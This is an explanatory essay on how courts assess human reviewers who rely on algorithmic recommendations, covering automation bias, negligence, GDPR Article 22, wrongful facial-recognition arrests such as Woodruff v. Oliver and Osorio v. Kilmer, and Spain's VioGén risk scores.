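# How courts judge human reviewers who defer to algorithmic recommendations

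## Who reviews algorithmic recommendations, and how the law can judge them

In human review of algorithmic recommendations, a computer model recommends a decision and a person, the reviewer, approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Banks use this process for credit decisions, police forces for identifying suspects, hospitals for reading scans, and public authorities for decisions on benefits and visas. When a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation and it harms somebody, a court may have to decide how much checking the reviewer owed that person, and sometimes whether the approval was a human decision at all.

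*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, offers a simple example from consumer credit. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to, for example, repay a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual lending decisions. The German court hearing her case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

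Suppose a bank's loan officer opens an application and finds an algorithmic score that means "decline". She can refuse the loan, or she can override the recommendation and grant it. The override rate is the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the recommendation. At a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the override rate for those applicants is close to zero. The scores may be so good that careful officers seldom find a reason to disagree, or the officers may have stopped examining the applications. Accepting a recommendation without an examination that could have changed the result is called rubber-stamping, and an outsider may be unable to distinguish it from honest agreement.

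### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output with too little checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) trace the idea to research on cockpit crews. They cite a 1996 definition by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

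Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong output. The loan officer makes one if she signs a refusal because of a low score based on a debt the applicant has already paid, even though the receipt is in the file. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The officer makes one if she lends to another applicant without reading his payslips, which are obvious forgeries, because the software gave him a good score and raised no alarm. Recommendations tend to lead to errors of commission and alert systems to errors of omission, and many products both recommend actions and raise alerts.

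The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission affects what a claimant can prove. A claimant alleging an error of commission can cite the recommendation on record with the reviewer's signature. When the error is one of omission, the system gave no warning, so the claimant has to show that a careful reviewer would have looked for the problem without one.

A reviewer can also err by relying on an accurate output. Kazim and Tomlinson describe officials who rely on a correct score and overlook everything else that matters, and officials who use a score designed for one type of decision for a different type. A housing office would make the second mistake if it chose tenants by their loan scores, even if those scores predicted repayment well.

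Researchers disagree about how common the bias is. A 2012 review of 74 papers, which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, found it fairly robust across fields, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, found no sign so far that judges over-rely on risk scores. A court therefore cannot presume bias just because a computer was involved. Proving bias is also not enough for a claimant to win, because bias is a psychological finding and she must still show that the facts meet a legal test.

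### Five legal questions

A reviewer is careless, in the sense used in negligence law, if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person in that role would take, which is known as the standard of care. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a claimant normally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. It summarises a legal statement on AI and English private law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the UK Ministry of Justice. In the Taskforce's view, professionals could be negligent for using an unsuitable model or failing to validate its output, and what counts as reasonable care changes over time. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, lists further failures from the statement, including not understanding the technology's limits and not maintaining appropriate human oversight. It also notes that a professional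 could in some situations be liable for not using AI. If that is right, then as models improve, reviewers may need as good a reason to reject a reliable tool as to accept a doubtful one. However, the statement is a forecast by lawyers. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* points out that few AI liability cases have yet reached the courts.

*Was the reviewer reckless or dishonest?* Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious risk of being wrong, and it is harder to prove than negligence. It matters most in US constitutional claims against police, brought under a federal statute known as Section 1983. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a woman whom Detroit police had arrested after a facial recognition search sued the officer who had requested the arrest warrant. A warrant that is valid on its face and approved by a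 magistrate is normally a complete defence. To overcome it, the claimant must prove that the officer made false statements or omissions knowingly and deliberately, or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that they were material to probable cause, the reasonable grounds for belief that an arrest requires. To test materiality, the court removes the false statements, adds the omitted facts and considers whether probable cause remains. The judge accepted that one of the officer's omissions "may have been negligent" but still ruled for the officer. Requiring proof of knowledge or recklessness can favour a reviewer who checked little, because she cannot knowingly conceal facts she never learned.

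Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without real human involvement. Because the test is whether a human was really involved, a reviewer's care or honesty does not settle the matter. The Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

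The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, its Article 22C has required similar safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). The safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the result. An organisation can therefore avoid these duties by showing that a person decided, but it may be mistaken in believing that one did. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, found that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, while the evidence pointed to solely automated ones.

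In judicial review, the procedure for challenging public authorities, courts ask whether the official exercised the discretion that the law gave them. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that the court examines whether the process was fair, the authority stayed within its powers and the result was rational, and typically leaves the merits of the decision alone. An official with discretion must consider the individual case, and may not "fetter" the discretion by following a policy blindly or improperly delegate it by letting somebody else dictate the result. The rule is not specific to AI, and Sales cites a 1992 case about a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others. He suggests that using an automated system could be lawful where the official can show meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to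 change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data.

Officials also have a duty of inquiry. Under the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, they must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. But a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient.

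Automation bias is also hard to prove. Courts had not yet applied these principles to it when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023. Kazim and Tomlinson expected the best evidence to be data on how often officials depart from the computer's prompts, which the government might not collect or publish. Sales notes that judicial review ordinarily proceeds without oral evidence or orders to disclose documents. A claimant will therefore rarely get to ask an official how long they looked at the file.

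*Did the organisation keep its promise of human review?* If a bank's terms say that a member of staff will assess every refused application, an applicant with an enforceable contract can sue for breach of that term. The dispute is then about what the promise meant, and a promise to "assess" demands more than a promise to "approve". If the bank guaranteed the review outright, it cannot defend a failure by showing that its staff did their best. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects contract to be the main way to allocate AI liability in England, with negligence as the main framework where no contract does so.

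### The reviewer, the organisation and the decision

A court can judge the reviewer's conduct, the organisation's conduct or the decision itself, and a finding on one does not settle the others. In *Woodruff*, the City of Detroit had left the case by agreement before the ruling, so the court judged only the officer and did not decide whether the city had given its officers adequate training or rules.

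Some reviewers are immune from lawsuits. A US federal court upheld immunity for a judge who had allegedly left an entire ruling to AI, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. A higher court can still reverse an immune judge's ruling on appeal if it is wrong.

An organisation can be liable for its employee's wrong or for its own. An employer may be vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee committed while using AI. According to Slaughter and May's summary, this liability does not extend to the tool, because a tool is not a person. If the model was wrong but the employee took reasonable care, the claimant must show that the organisation itself was at fault, for example because it bought a poor system or gave each officer two minutes per file. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,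 a policy institute at Georgetown University, argues that such choices matter because automation bias becomes more likely when an organisation's policies do not match its goals.

Legislators have also placed duties directly on organisations. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Deployers must assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to a penalty when no human has reviewed a decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Articles 13 and 22, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human review between 2018 and 2022,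 and Uber has appealed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

A court can also judge the decision itself, and set it aside without blaming anyone. If a judicial review succeeds, the authority usually has to decide again, and it may lawfully reach the same result once it has considered the case properly.

The answers can differ widely, as the loan officer's refusal shows. Suppose she had full authority to override the algorithm's recommendation, spent less than a minute on the file and never saw the receipt for the paid debt. The bank's terms promised an individual assessment.

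A court would probably find her careless if a reasonable loan officer would have read the file. The negligence claim could still fail, because English law restricts the duty to protect others from purely financial loss. She would probably not be found reckless, since she did not know about the receipt and nothing had warned her of it. The US constitutional claim is not available against a private bank, but the same reasoning about recklessness would help a detective who treated a facial recognition match in the same way. Under Article 22, her power to override the score carries little weight if she and her colleagues routinely apply it. Judicial review is not normally available against a private lender, but if she had worked for a public loan scheme, the unread receipt would support an argument that she ignored a relevant consideration. In contract, the applicant has a good case that glancing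 at a score is not an individual assessment.

If the bank removes the officer and the software refuses the loan by itself, the refusal is unlawful under Article 22 unless an exception applies, even if the score is accurate and nobody has made a careless mistake about the applicant. But an officer who reads every page, telephones the creditor and gets a false answer may satisfy all five tests and still refuse a loan that the applicant deserved.

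### What a ruling decides at each stage of a lawsuit

Many of the rulings on human review are preliminary, and their weight depends on how far the case had progressed. A US civil case starts with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the claim fails in law even if the allegations are true. The judge assumes they are true when deciding the motion. If a plaintiff alleges that a company's staff signed refusals without reading them, and the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff can look for evidence, but the court has not yet found that the allegation is true.

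Summary judgment usually comes after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. The judge then decides the case on that evidence without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law entitles one side to win. The judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, and must refuse the motion if a reasonable jury could find for that side. *Woodruff* ended in summary judgment for the officer. Such a ruling carries more weight than one on a motion to dismiss because it rests on evidence, although no jury has heard the witnesses.

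A verdict is the jury's decision after a trial. If there is no jury, the judge makes the findings instead. No one chooses between conflicting accounts of what the reviewer did until this point. But juries seldom give reasons, so readers may learn from a verdict who won but little about how much checking would have been enough.

A settlement ends a case by agreement, often for money, and sets no rule for later courts, but it can accompany a change in practice. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly accused of shoplifting after a facial recognition error, settled for $300,000, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*. The police have since changed their policy and say that a facial recognition match, or a photo lineup built from one, is no longer enough by itself for an arrest.

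A national court may refer a question about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. In OQ's case, the Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of Article 22, and her claim went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

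## Arrests after a facial recognition match: Woodruff v. Oliver and Osorio v. Kilmer

In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (August 2025) and *Osorio v. Kilmer* (November 2026), two people wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search sued the police officers who had acted on the match. The Michigan court in *Woodruff* ruled for the officer without a trial, while the Kentucky court in *Osorio* let the claim go ahead. A judicial officer had signed an arrest warrant in each case, so the suits concern both how far police must check a match and what they must disclose about it.

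Fifteen people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, has taken part in several of these cases.

### How a face search produces a suspect

A face search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It compares that list with the one for each photograph in a database, such as a police force's mug shots, and scores each pair for similarity. It then ranks the most similar faces, which are called candidates. An analyst decides whether any candidate is worth treating as a lead.

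The score measures how closely two pictures resemble each other, not the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on how many faces the software compared and whether the right one was among them. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger in 10,000 for the person in the picture. A search of 500,000 photographs will then return about 50 strangers, plus the right person if the police have a photograph of them. If they don't, every candidate is wrong, including the one ranked first.

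Better software makes fewer of these mistakes. But when the right person isn't in the database, it is better at finding the closest lookalike, who is the hardest candidate for a human reviewer to reject.

### From 73 candidates to one warrant

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the events leading to Porcha Woodruff's arrest. On 29 January 2023 a man reported a carjacking at gunpoint in Detroit. He said a woman he had picked up earlier that day left his car for a black Tahoe, and a man then got out of the Tahoe and robbed him. Police officer LaShauntia Oliver took over the investigation the next day. After an unidentified woman returned the victim's stolen phone to a petrol station, Oliver watched the station's security footage and judged that the woman fitted the description of the passenger. Oliver sent images from the footage to the department's Crime Intelligence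 Unit and asked for a facial recognition search.

The search produced 73 candidates. Nathan Howell, the investigator who ran it, narrowed them down to one lead, Woodruff. A crime analyst peer-reviewed his choice and the unit's executive manager confirmed it.

On the day of the search, police also found the stolen car and arrested the man driving it. Officers showed him a picture of the woman. He called her "Trinidad Trinity" and said they were Facebook friends, but soon added that he could not remember her last name. The victim now also said the woman's name was Trinidad. The police therefore had a possible way to identify her without relying on the face search.

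The next day the victim looked at a lineup of six photographs. Another detective had prepared it, using a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff rather than the picture the search had found. The victim picked Woodruff and said he had spent several hours with the woman before the robbery. Oliver, who was present, asked whether he was sure, and he said yes. She checked Woodruff's criminal history and wrote a request for an arrest warrant. A police captain approved the request, a county prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

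By then seven officials, from Howell to the magistrate, had endorsed some step in the process. The victim was shown Woodruff's photograph because of Howell's choice, and the later approvals relied on what the victim then said. The seven endorsements were therefore not separate identifications.

Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February. As soon as Oliver saw that Woodruff was eight months pregnant, she realised that Woodruff could not be the woman in the footage. Oliver told her superior, who instructed her to keep the interview short. She later testified that she did not have the authority to decide whether to hold Woodruff, because she could not disregard a valid warrant. She tried to reach the prosecutor's office but failed. At the arraignment she told the magistrate that the police had the wrong person, and he replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff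 spent 10 hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The charges stood until 7 March.

Oliver could start the request for a warrant on her own judgment, but she could not undo the mistake once the magistrate had signed the warrant, even though she now had better information than anyone who had approved it.

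Two days after the arrest, Oliver applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. She wrote that she had probable cause to believe the records would provide evidence, but she did not mention the pregnancy or a large tattoo on Woodruff's arm that did not match the suspect's description. A judge signed that warrant as well. Oliver said the police never carried out the search. The court did not rely on the episode when it analysed the arrest.

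### Why the officer won

The court explained that probable cause takes "more than mere suspicion" but less than prima facie proof, which is evidence that would establish a point if nobody rebutted it. Police can therefore have probable cause to arrest an innocent person. They need grounds to believe both that somebody committed a crime and that the person they want to arrest was involved.

Oliver's affidavit, the sworn statement supporting her request, described the woman's move to the Tahoe, footage of her and a man tugging at the victim, and the victim's suspicion that she had drugged him. The court held that this gave probable cause to believe that "Trinidad" had helped with the robbery. But this evidence could incriminate Woodruff only if she was Trinidad, and the link between them came from the face search and the lineup.

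Oliver first argued that she had not violated Woodruff's rights because other officers made the arrest. The court disagreed because she had led the investigation, written the affidavit and submitted the request, which was enough involvement for a false arrest claim. An officer who accepts a match and passes it on can therefore be responsible for an arrest that other officers make.

Woodruff's lawyers then argued that a minimal investigation would have cleared her, because Oliver could have driven fifteen minutes to Woodruff's house and seen that she was pregnant. The court answered that a judge reviewing whether a warrant had enough support on its face looks only within the "four corners" of the affidavit, so steps the officer never took are irrelevant. It added that the lawyers had cited no applicable law requiring an officer to investigate further when she knew of no evidence of innocence.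 They relied on *Weser v. Goodson*, but the line they presented as its holding was the opinion's summary of one side's argument, which quoted an earlier case, *Kuehl v. Burtis*. *Kuehl* would not have helped them either. In that case, a different appeals court denied immunity to an officer who had ignored plainly exculpatory evidence. The judge pointed out that Oliver had not ignored evidence of the pregnancy, because she did not have it.

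That left the exception for material falsehoods and omissions made knowingly or recklessly. Woodruff's lawyers identified three omissions from the affidavit: the age of the lineup photograph, the tattoo and the pregnancy. A colleague had chosen the photograph, and nothing indicated that Oliver knew it was eight years old, or that she knew of the pregnancy when she wrote the request.

The tattoo was a stronger point for Woodruff, because the criminal history that Oliver read before drafting the affidavit recorded one on Woodruff's upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the footage. The judge still found the discrepancy immaterial, because the tattoo might have been small, faded, removed or out of view. She added that leaving it out of the affidavit "may have been negligent", but that Woodruff had not shown the omission to be deliberate or reckless.

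The remark about negligence could not help Woodruff, because none of her five remaining claims was for negligence. Her false arrest claims under Michigan law and the part of her emotional distress claim about the investigation also depended on a lack of probable cause. Her federal malicious prosecution claim failed partly because Oliver had told her own supervisors, the magistrate and the prosecutor about the mistake, and no reasonable jury could find that doing so helped the prosecution.

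Oliver did not visit Woodruff's house. If she had, and had noticed the pregnancy but not disclosed it, her legal position would have been much worse.

### What the judge said about the match

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argued that the role of facial recognition had left the warrant without probable cause. The ACLU was not a party to the case, and Woodruff's side said at a hearing in April 2025 that it was not adopting the argument. US courts normally decide only the points that the parties raise, so Judge Judith Levy declined to consider it. She nevertheless called the ACLU's points about the technology's limits "compelling" and spent several pages on them. Those pages do not bind later courts, but they show what another claimant could argue.

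Some of her concerns were about the search itself. The image was a low-quality screenshot, and the woman in it wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The ACLU had submitted studies that found high rates of false matches for women, young people and people of colour. It also alleged that the database held only Michigan arrest photographs. If so, and if Trinidad had never been arrested in Michigan, the search could not have found her.

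The judge was no more confident about the human review. The ACLU had cited research suggesting that people who check face search results may fail to correct the software's errors and can even make them worse. In Woodruff's case, the court had no evidence of how Howell had narrowed 73 faces to one. Oliver's lawyers said that FBI training had enabled him to do it and that the analyst who reviewed his work had similar training, but the exhibits they cited documented neither the training nor the method. Their expert said that Howell had completed an FBI-sponsored course, but did not make clear how he knew this or explain how anyone had narrowed the list.

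Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the two confirmations were real checks. The analyst may have compared all 73 faces with the screenshot, or may have looked only at Woodruff's photograph and agreed that it resembled the screenshot. That agreement would be weak evidence, because the software had selected her photograph for its resemblance.

### Why the lineup added so little

The same difficulty affects a lineup. Police normally suspect someone for a reason unrelated to their face, such as a fingerprint or a tip, and place that person's photograph among others that fit the witness's description. If the suspect is innocent, the witness has no special reason to choose them, so an identification is useful new evidence. A face search removes that safeguard because it picks suspects who resemble the person the witness saw, so even an innocent suspect is likely to be the best match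 in the lineup.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a suspect's resemblance to the culprit can weaken a lineup identification. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is in the lineup, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time in an ordinary lineup. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty (60 ÷ 10). If the police thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the lineup, the pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to about 86%. Now suppose the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time. A pick is then only one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty (60 ÷ 40), and it raises the probability from 50% to just 60%, even if the witness is equally honest and confident.

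The lineup in Woodruff's case had some evidential value. The victim had spent hours with the woman, and the lineup photograph was not the one the search had returned. But it still showed the person the search had selected, and the victim had said that he drank with the woman, felt very tired and passed out, and that she might have drugged him.

US courts ordinarily accept an eyewitness identification as probable cause unless the officer has reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. The argument that Woodruff disclaimed would have raised the question of whether choosing the suspect through a face search gives the officer such a reason. There is a good case that it does, at least when the police have no other evidence. But probable cause is a low standard, and an officer in early 2023 might not have understood how the search affected the lineup.

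### Qualified immunity

Woodruff might have lost even if the court had found that the warrant lacked probable cause. Qualified immunity protects US officials from paying damages under Section 1983 unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Once an officer raises this defence, the claimant has to show both that the officer violated a right and that the right was clearly established. The officer must have had "fair warning" from existing law, which usually means an earlier case with sufficiently similar facts.

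In a footnote, Judge Levy wrote that Oliver would probably have had immunity even if her reliance on facial recognition had left the warrant without probable cause. Neither the parties nor the ACLU had found a case that would have put her on notice that such reliance was unlawful.

This requirement is hard on the first people a new technology harms, because they need a precedent that courts can set only by deciding a case like theirs. The Supreme Court also allows judges to grant immunity without first deciding whether the official broke the law, so a case can end without setting a precedent for the next claimant.

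### Osorio v. Kilmer

Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, accusing him of relying on facial recognition alone to identify the suspect. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

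On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Kilmer did not have qualified immunity at this stage.

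The judge has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. If documents and testimony show that the detective made other checks, he can still ask for summary judgment, and a jury could find for him after a trial. Oliver won at a later stage, after she had given evidence and both sides had searched the files.

The difference in procedural stage does not fully explain the difference in outcome. Osorio alleges that nothing corroborated the match, whereas Oliver had a victim who picked Woodruff's photograph and said he was sure. A court could apply Judge Meredith's rule to Woodruff's arrest and still rule for Oliver if it accepted the lineup as corroboration. Woodruff's side chose not to raise the question of whether a court should accept it, and the Kentucky ruling does not appear to answer that question.

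The two cases also involved different omissions. Woodruff's lawyers complained that Oliver had left out facts about Woodruff, two of which Oliver apparently did not know. Judge Meredith was concerned that Kilmer had left out how he reached his conclusion, which a detective necessarily knows. A claimant who relies on the second kind of omission avoids much of the difficulty that defeated Woodruff, but must still show that the detective misled the magistrate deliberately or recklessly. The argument works best against an officer who only accepted the match, because a full account of the method would have described nothing else.

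The rulings are harder to reconcile on immunity. Judge Levy thought that no precedent had warned officers about relying on facial recognition, while Judge Meredith refused immunity to an officer accused of relying on it. The judges may have been considering different rights. Little precedent addresses a right to be free from arrest on a face match followed by a lineup, but the right to be free from arrest on a warrant that an officer obtained by hiding the weakness of his evidence has been settled for decades, regardless of the technology used. The second right fits Osorio's allegations better than it would have fit the evidence against Oliver.

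Neither judge's decision binds the other, but Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so a ruling by its court of appeals would bind both courts. An officer can usually appeal a denial of qualified immunity before trial if the dispute is about the law, which makes immunity a likely route for the question to reach a higher court. Until a higher court rules, *Osorio* may help later claimants show fair warning, since Judge Levy mentions in a footnote that decisions of courts within the circuit are a possible source of such warning. A single preliminary ruling by a trial judge would still be weak support, because elsewhere in her opinion she cites the Supreme Court's requirement of controlling law or a "robust consensus" of persuasive cases.

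### When police conceal the source of an identification

A similar argument about concealment arose from a search warrant in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case. After a killing on a Cleveland street in February 2024, police obtained footage from a nearby convenience store of a man who resembled the suspect. A state intelligence group ran his image through Clearview AI's software, and the police then applied for a warrant against Qeyeon Tolbert. The ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns About Use Facial Recognition Technology* accuses the police of hiding their reliance on facial recognition in the application.

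The trial judge excluded the evidence from the search, and the state appealed. In a brief supporting Tolbert, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and the ACLU argued that the exclusion was right because the detective had made false statements intentionally or recklessly. Woodruff failed to meet essentially the same test, which the Supreme Court established for criminal cases in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) and courts later used in claims for damages. A criminal defendant who meets the test gets the evidence excluded. Qualified immunity does not prevent this, because the defendant is not seeking money from the officer.

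The identification in *Tolbert* also depended on police being right that the customer was the killer. A detective testified that police linked the two by the customer's "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to court records quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The face search could show only who the customer was, so even a correct match would have led police to the wrong man if the customer was not the killer. Oliver had similarly judged that the woman who returned the phone was the victim's passenger.

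An officer can also conceal results that point away from the suspect. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, was arrested for an attempted child abduction after a 93% facial recognition match, and is suing over the arrest. In a proposed amended complaint filed on 30 November 2026, he alleges that police had other results that cast doubt on the match. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports that these included contradictory face searches and licence-plate data with no hits for Dillon's vehicles. The judge who signed the warrant allegedly saw none of them.

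If Dillon can prove that the officers who sought the warrant knew of those results, his case will be stronger than Woodruff's on the point she lost. The police would have already done the checks and reported only the result that supported an arrest, so he would not have to argue that they should have investigated further.

A magistrate can question the source of evidence only if somebody discloses it. Disclosure can change the result. An Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drink-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had drafted the report with AI (Henderson (2026), *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). Even with disclosure, a magistrate who reads that trained analysts confirmed a match and that the victim then picked the same person may find the account more convincing than it deserves, unless the officer also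 explains why the two are connected.

### From the officer to the department

People other than Oliver made many of the decisions that led to Woodruff's arrest, such as which database to use, what rules to set for confirming a match and whether a lineup could follow directly from a search. A claim against the city can address those decisions. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), US cities have been liable under Section 1983 for harm that their own policies or customs cause, but not merely for employing an officer who broke the law. A claimant who alleges poor training must show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which is again much more than carelessness. But the claimant does not have to overcome qualified immunity, because cities do not have it. The court did not rule on such a claim in Woodruff's case because Detroit had left the case by agreement.

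A department's rules can also affect a case against an individual officer. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police treated facial recognition matches only as leads and did not allow a match alone to establish identity. Breaking an internal rule does not in itself violate the Constitution, but an officer who knows the rule will find it harder to claim that he was unaware of the risk. That may help a claimant prove recklessness where Woodruff could not.

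Under Detroit's changed policy, police who have a match and a lineup identification must also have "additional independent reliable evidence" before they seek an arrest warrant. Insurance Journal attributes the city's change of practice to Woodruff's arrest and another case. The city had settled with Robert Williams before the *Woodruff* ruling. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

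The Detroit rule is stricter than anything Judge Levy required of Oliver. It applies regardless of the officer's honesty or knowledge. It also treats the search and the lineup as too closely connected to support an arrest without other evidence. If the rule had been in force in February 2023, Oliver would have needed evidence, independent of the face search, that tied Woodruff to the carjacking. She could have looked for the Facebook friend whom the driver of the stolen car had named, or gone to see Woodruff before asking for the warrant.

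## Risk scores used by police and judges: Spain's VioGén system and State v. Loomis

Unlike a face match, which later evidence about a past crime can disprove, a risk score is a forecast. Its reviewer has to act before anyone knows the outcome. Spanish police use risk scores to decide how closely to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and many US judges see similar scores before sentencing. In 2020 a Spanish court ordered the state to pay compensation after police detected no risk to a woman whose husband then killed her. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for which the judge had cited a high score.

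### From questionnaire to protection

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the VioGén system in July 2007. The Guardia Civil, the National Police and regional and local forces use it together, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*. When a woman reports violence, an officer investigates and fills in a questionnaire. Under the police protocol, officers are to look into the violence itself, the suspect's history, both people's family and financial circumstances, and whether the woman has withdrawn a complaint.

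The software gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the results, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas based on reverse engineering. The psychologist in charge of the system told AlgorithmWatch (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*) that the answers most closely linked to repeat violence count for more, but would not disclose the formula. Until 2025, the total put each woman at one of five levels: *no apreciado* (no risk detected), low, medium, high or extreme. The officer could raise the level but not lower it.

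*La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) explains that a woman at the lowest risk level, *no apreciado*, received the same help as anyone who reports a crime. Police told her about her rights, advised her on protecting herself and gave her emergency telephone numbers. For women with low scores whose cases stayed open, officers made occasional discreet checks. Women at the top of the scale received an alarm button. Police also used a second questionnaire to reassess the danger, at intervals that depended on the level. But at *no apreciado* the protocol set no date for a new assessment unless a judge had issued a protection order, and police could mark the case inactive. A woman wrongly placed at that level was therefore also less likely to be reassessed.

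### How often officers keep the score

Officers keep VioGén's automatic risk level in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas repeats it in an audit and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm, although The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure is probably about right, but it is not a recent independent measurement.

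The 95% figure is also weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. The officer who reviews the risk level has usually supplied the answers behind it, so some human judgment comes before the score. An officer who is worried about a woman may resolve doubtful answers in the direction of danger and then have no reason to change the result. An officer who asks few questions will get a low score and find nothing in the file that contradicts it, and would count towards the 95% just as the first officer would.

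The software ranked the two lowest risk groups in the right order, but women in both reported being harmed again. According to Interior Ministry figures in the New York Times investigation, about 8% of women rated "no risk detected" and 14% of those rated low risk reported further harm.

The newspaper also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had put 55 of the victims at the two lowest risk levels. We cannot judge the scores from that number without knowing how many women were at those levels. If 80% of all women assessed were at those two levels, the other 20% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman at a higher level would have been about three times as likely to be killed. A system can therefore sort women usefully by risk and still place most of the victims in the lower-risk groups, because those groups are so large. This makes the officer's review more important,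 since the score alone cannot identify the few women in a large low-risk group who are in serious danger.

### The judgment of the Audiencia Nacional

On 17 September 2016 a woman reported her husband to the Guardia Civil in Sanlúcar la Mayor, in southern Spain, and asked for a protection order. The police assessed her risk as *no apreciado* ("not detected"). A local judge refused the order, and about a month later her husband killed her. Her parents and her two young sons claimed compensation from the state, and on 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against the central government, ruled in their favour.

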